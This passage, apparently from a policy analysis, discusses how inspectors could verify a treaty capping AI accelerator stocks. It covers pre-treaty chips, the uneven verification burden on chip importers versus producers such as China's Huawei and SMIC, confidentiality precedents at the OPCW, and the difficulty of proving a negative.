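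Chips made before the treaty leave another gap. Inspectors arriving in 2027 could trace Huawei's earlier Ascends only through the company's past sales records and visits to its customers. This gap should shrink, since AI chips typically last only a few years. After about five years, chips made under monitoring could provide most of the computing power in use.

### Bargaining between importers and producers

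Suppose a treaty limits two countries to 1 million accelerators each. One imports all its chips, and inspectors can use good trade records to count them to within 5%. The other imports only 34% of its chips, as China seemed to in early 2026, and inspectors can estimate its domestic output only to within 50%. The importer could hide about 50,000 chips within the margin of error, while the producer could hide about 330,000. The importer would have good reason to refuse the treaty unless the producer opened its factories to inspectors or accepted a lower limit.

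The United States imports many of its AI servers from Taiwan and Mexico, so Chinese analysts can track the growth in those imports from public statistics and compare it with American companies' accounts. American analysts have no equivalent data on Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington would therefore gain more from factory inspections, while Beijing could reasonably prefer a treaty based on trade records.

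Beijing would also have security reasons to refuse inspections. Inspectors at SMIC would learn its yields, its suppliers and which foreign machines it struggles to replace, and Washington could use that information to tighten export controls. China might demand relief from those controls in return for access, or limits on what inspectors could pass on. Strict confidentiality has a precedent at the OPCW, which still refers to one former owner of chemical weapons only as "a State Party" because that government asked for its name to be protected.

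Secrecy can also hurt a chip-producing state that declares its chips honestly, because the state has to show that it has no others. Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of proving a negative among the problems of AI verification. A country that imports all its chips can support its declaration with other countries' export records. China could declare every Ascend chip it owns and still be unable to convince the United States without opening its factories to inspection.

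A treaty that relied only on border records would also reward countries for making their own chips, since inspectors would have no record of the domestic chips that replaced imports. Delaying the treaty makes the problem worse, because every Ascend chip made before it begins will lack custody records from the factory.
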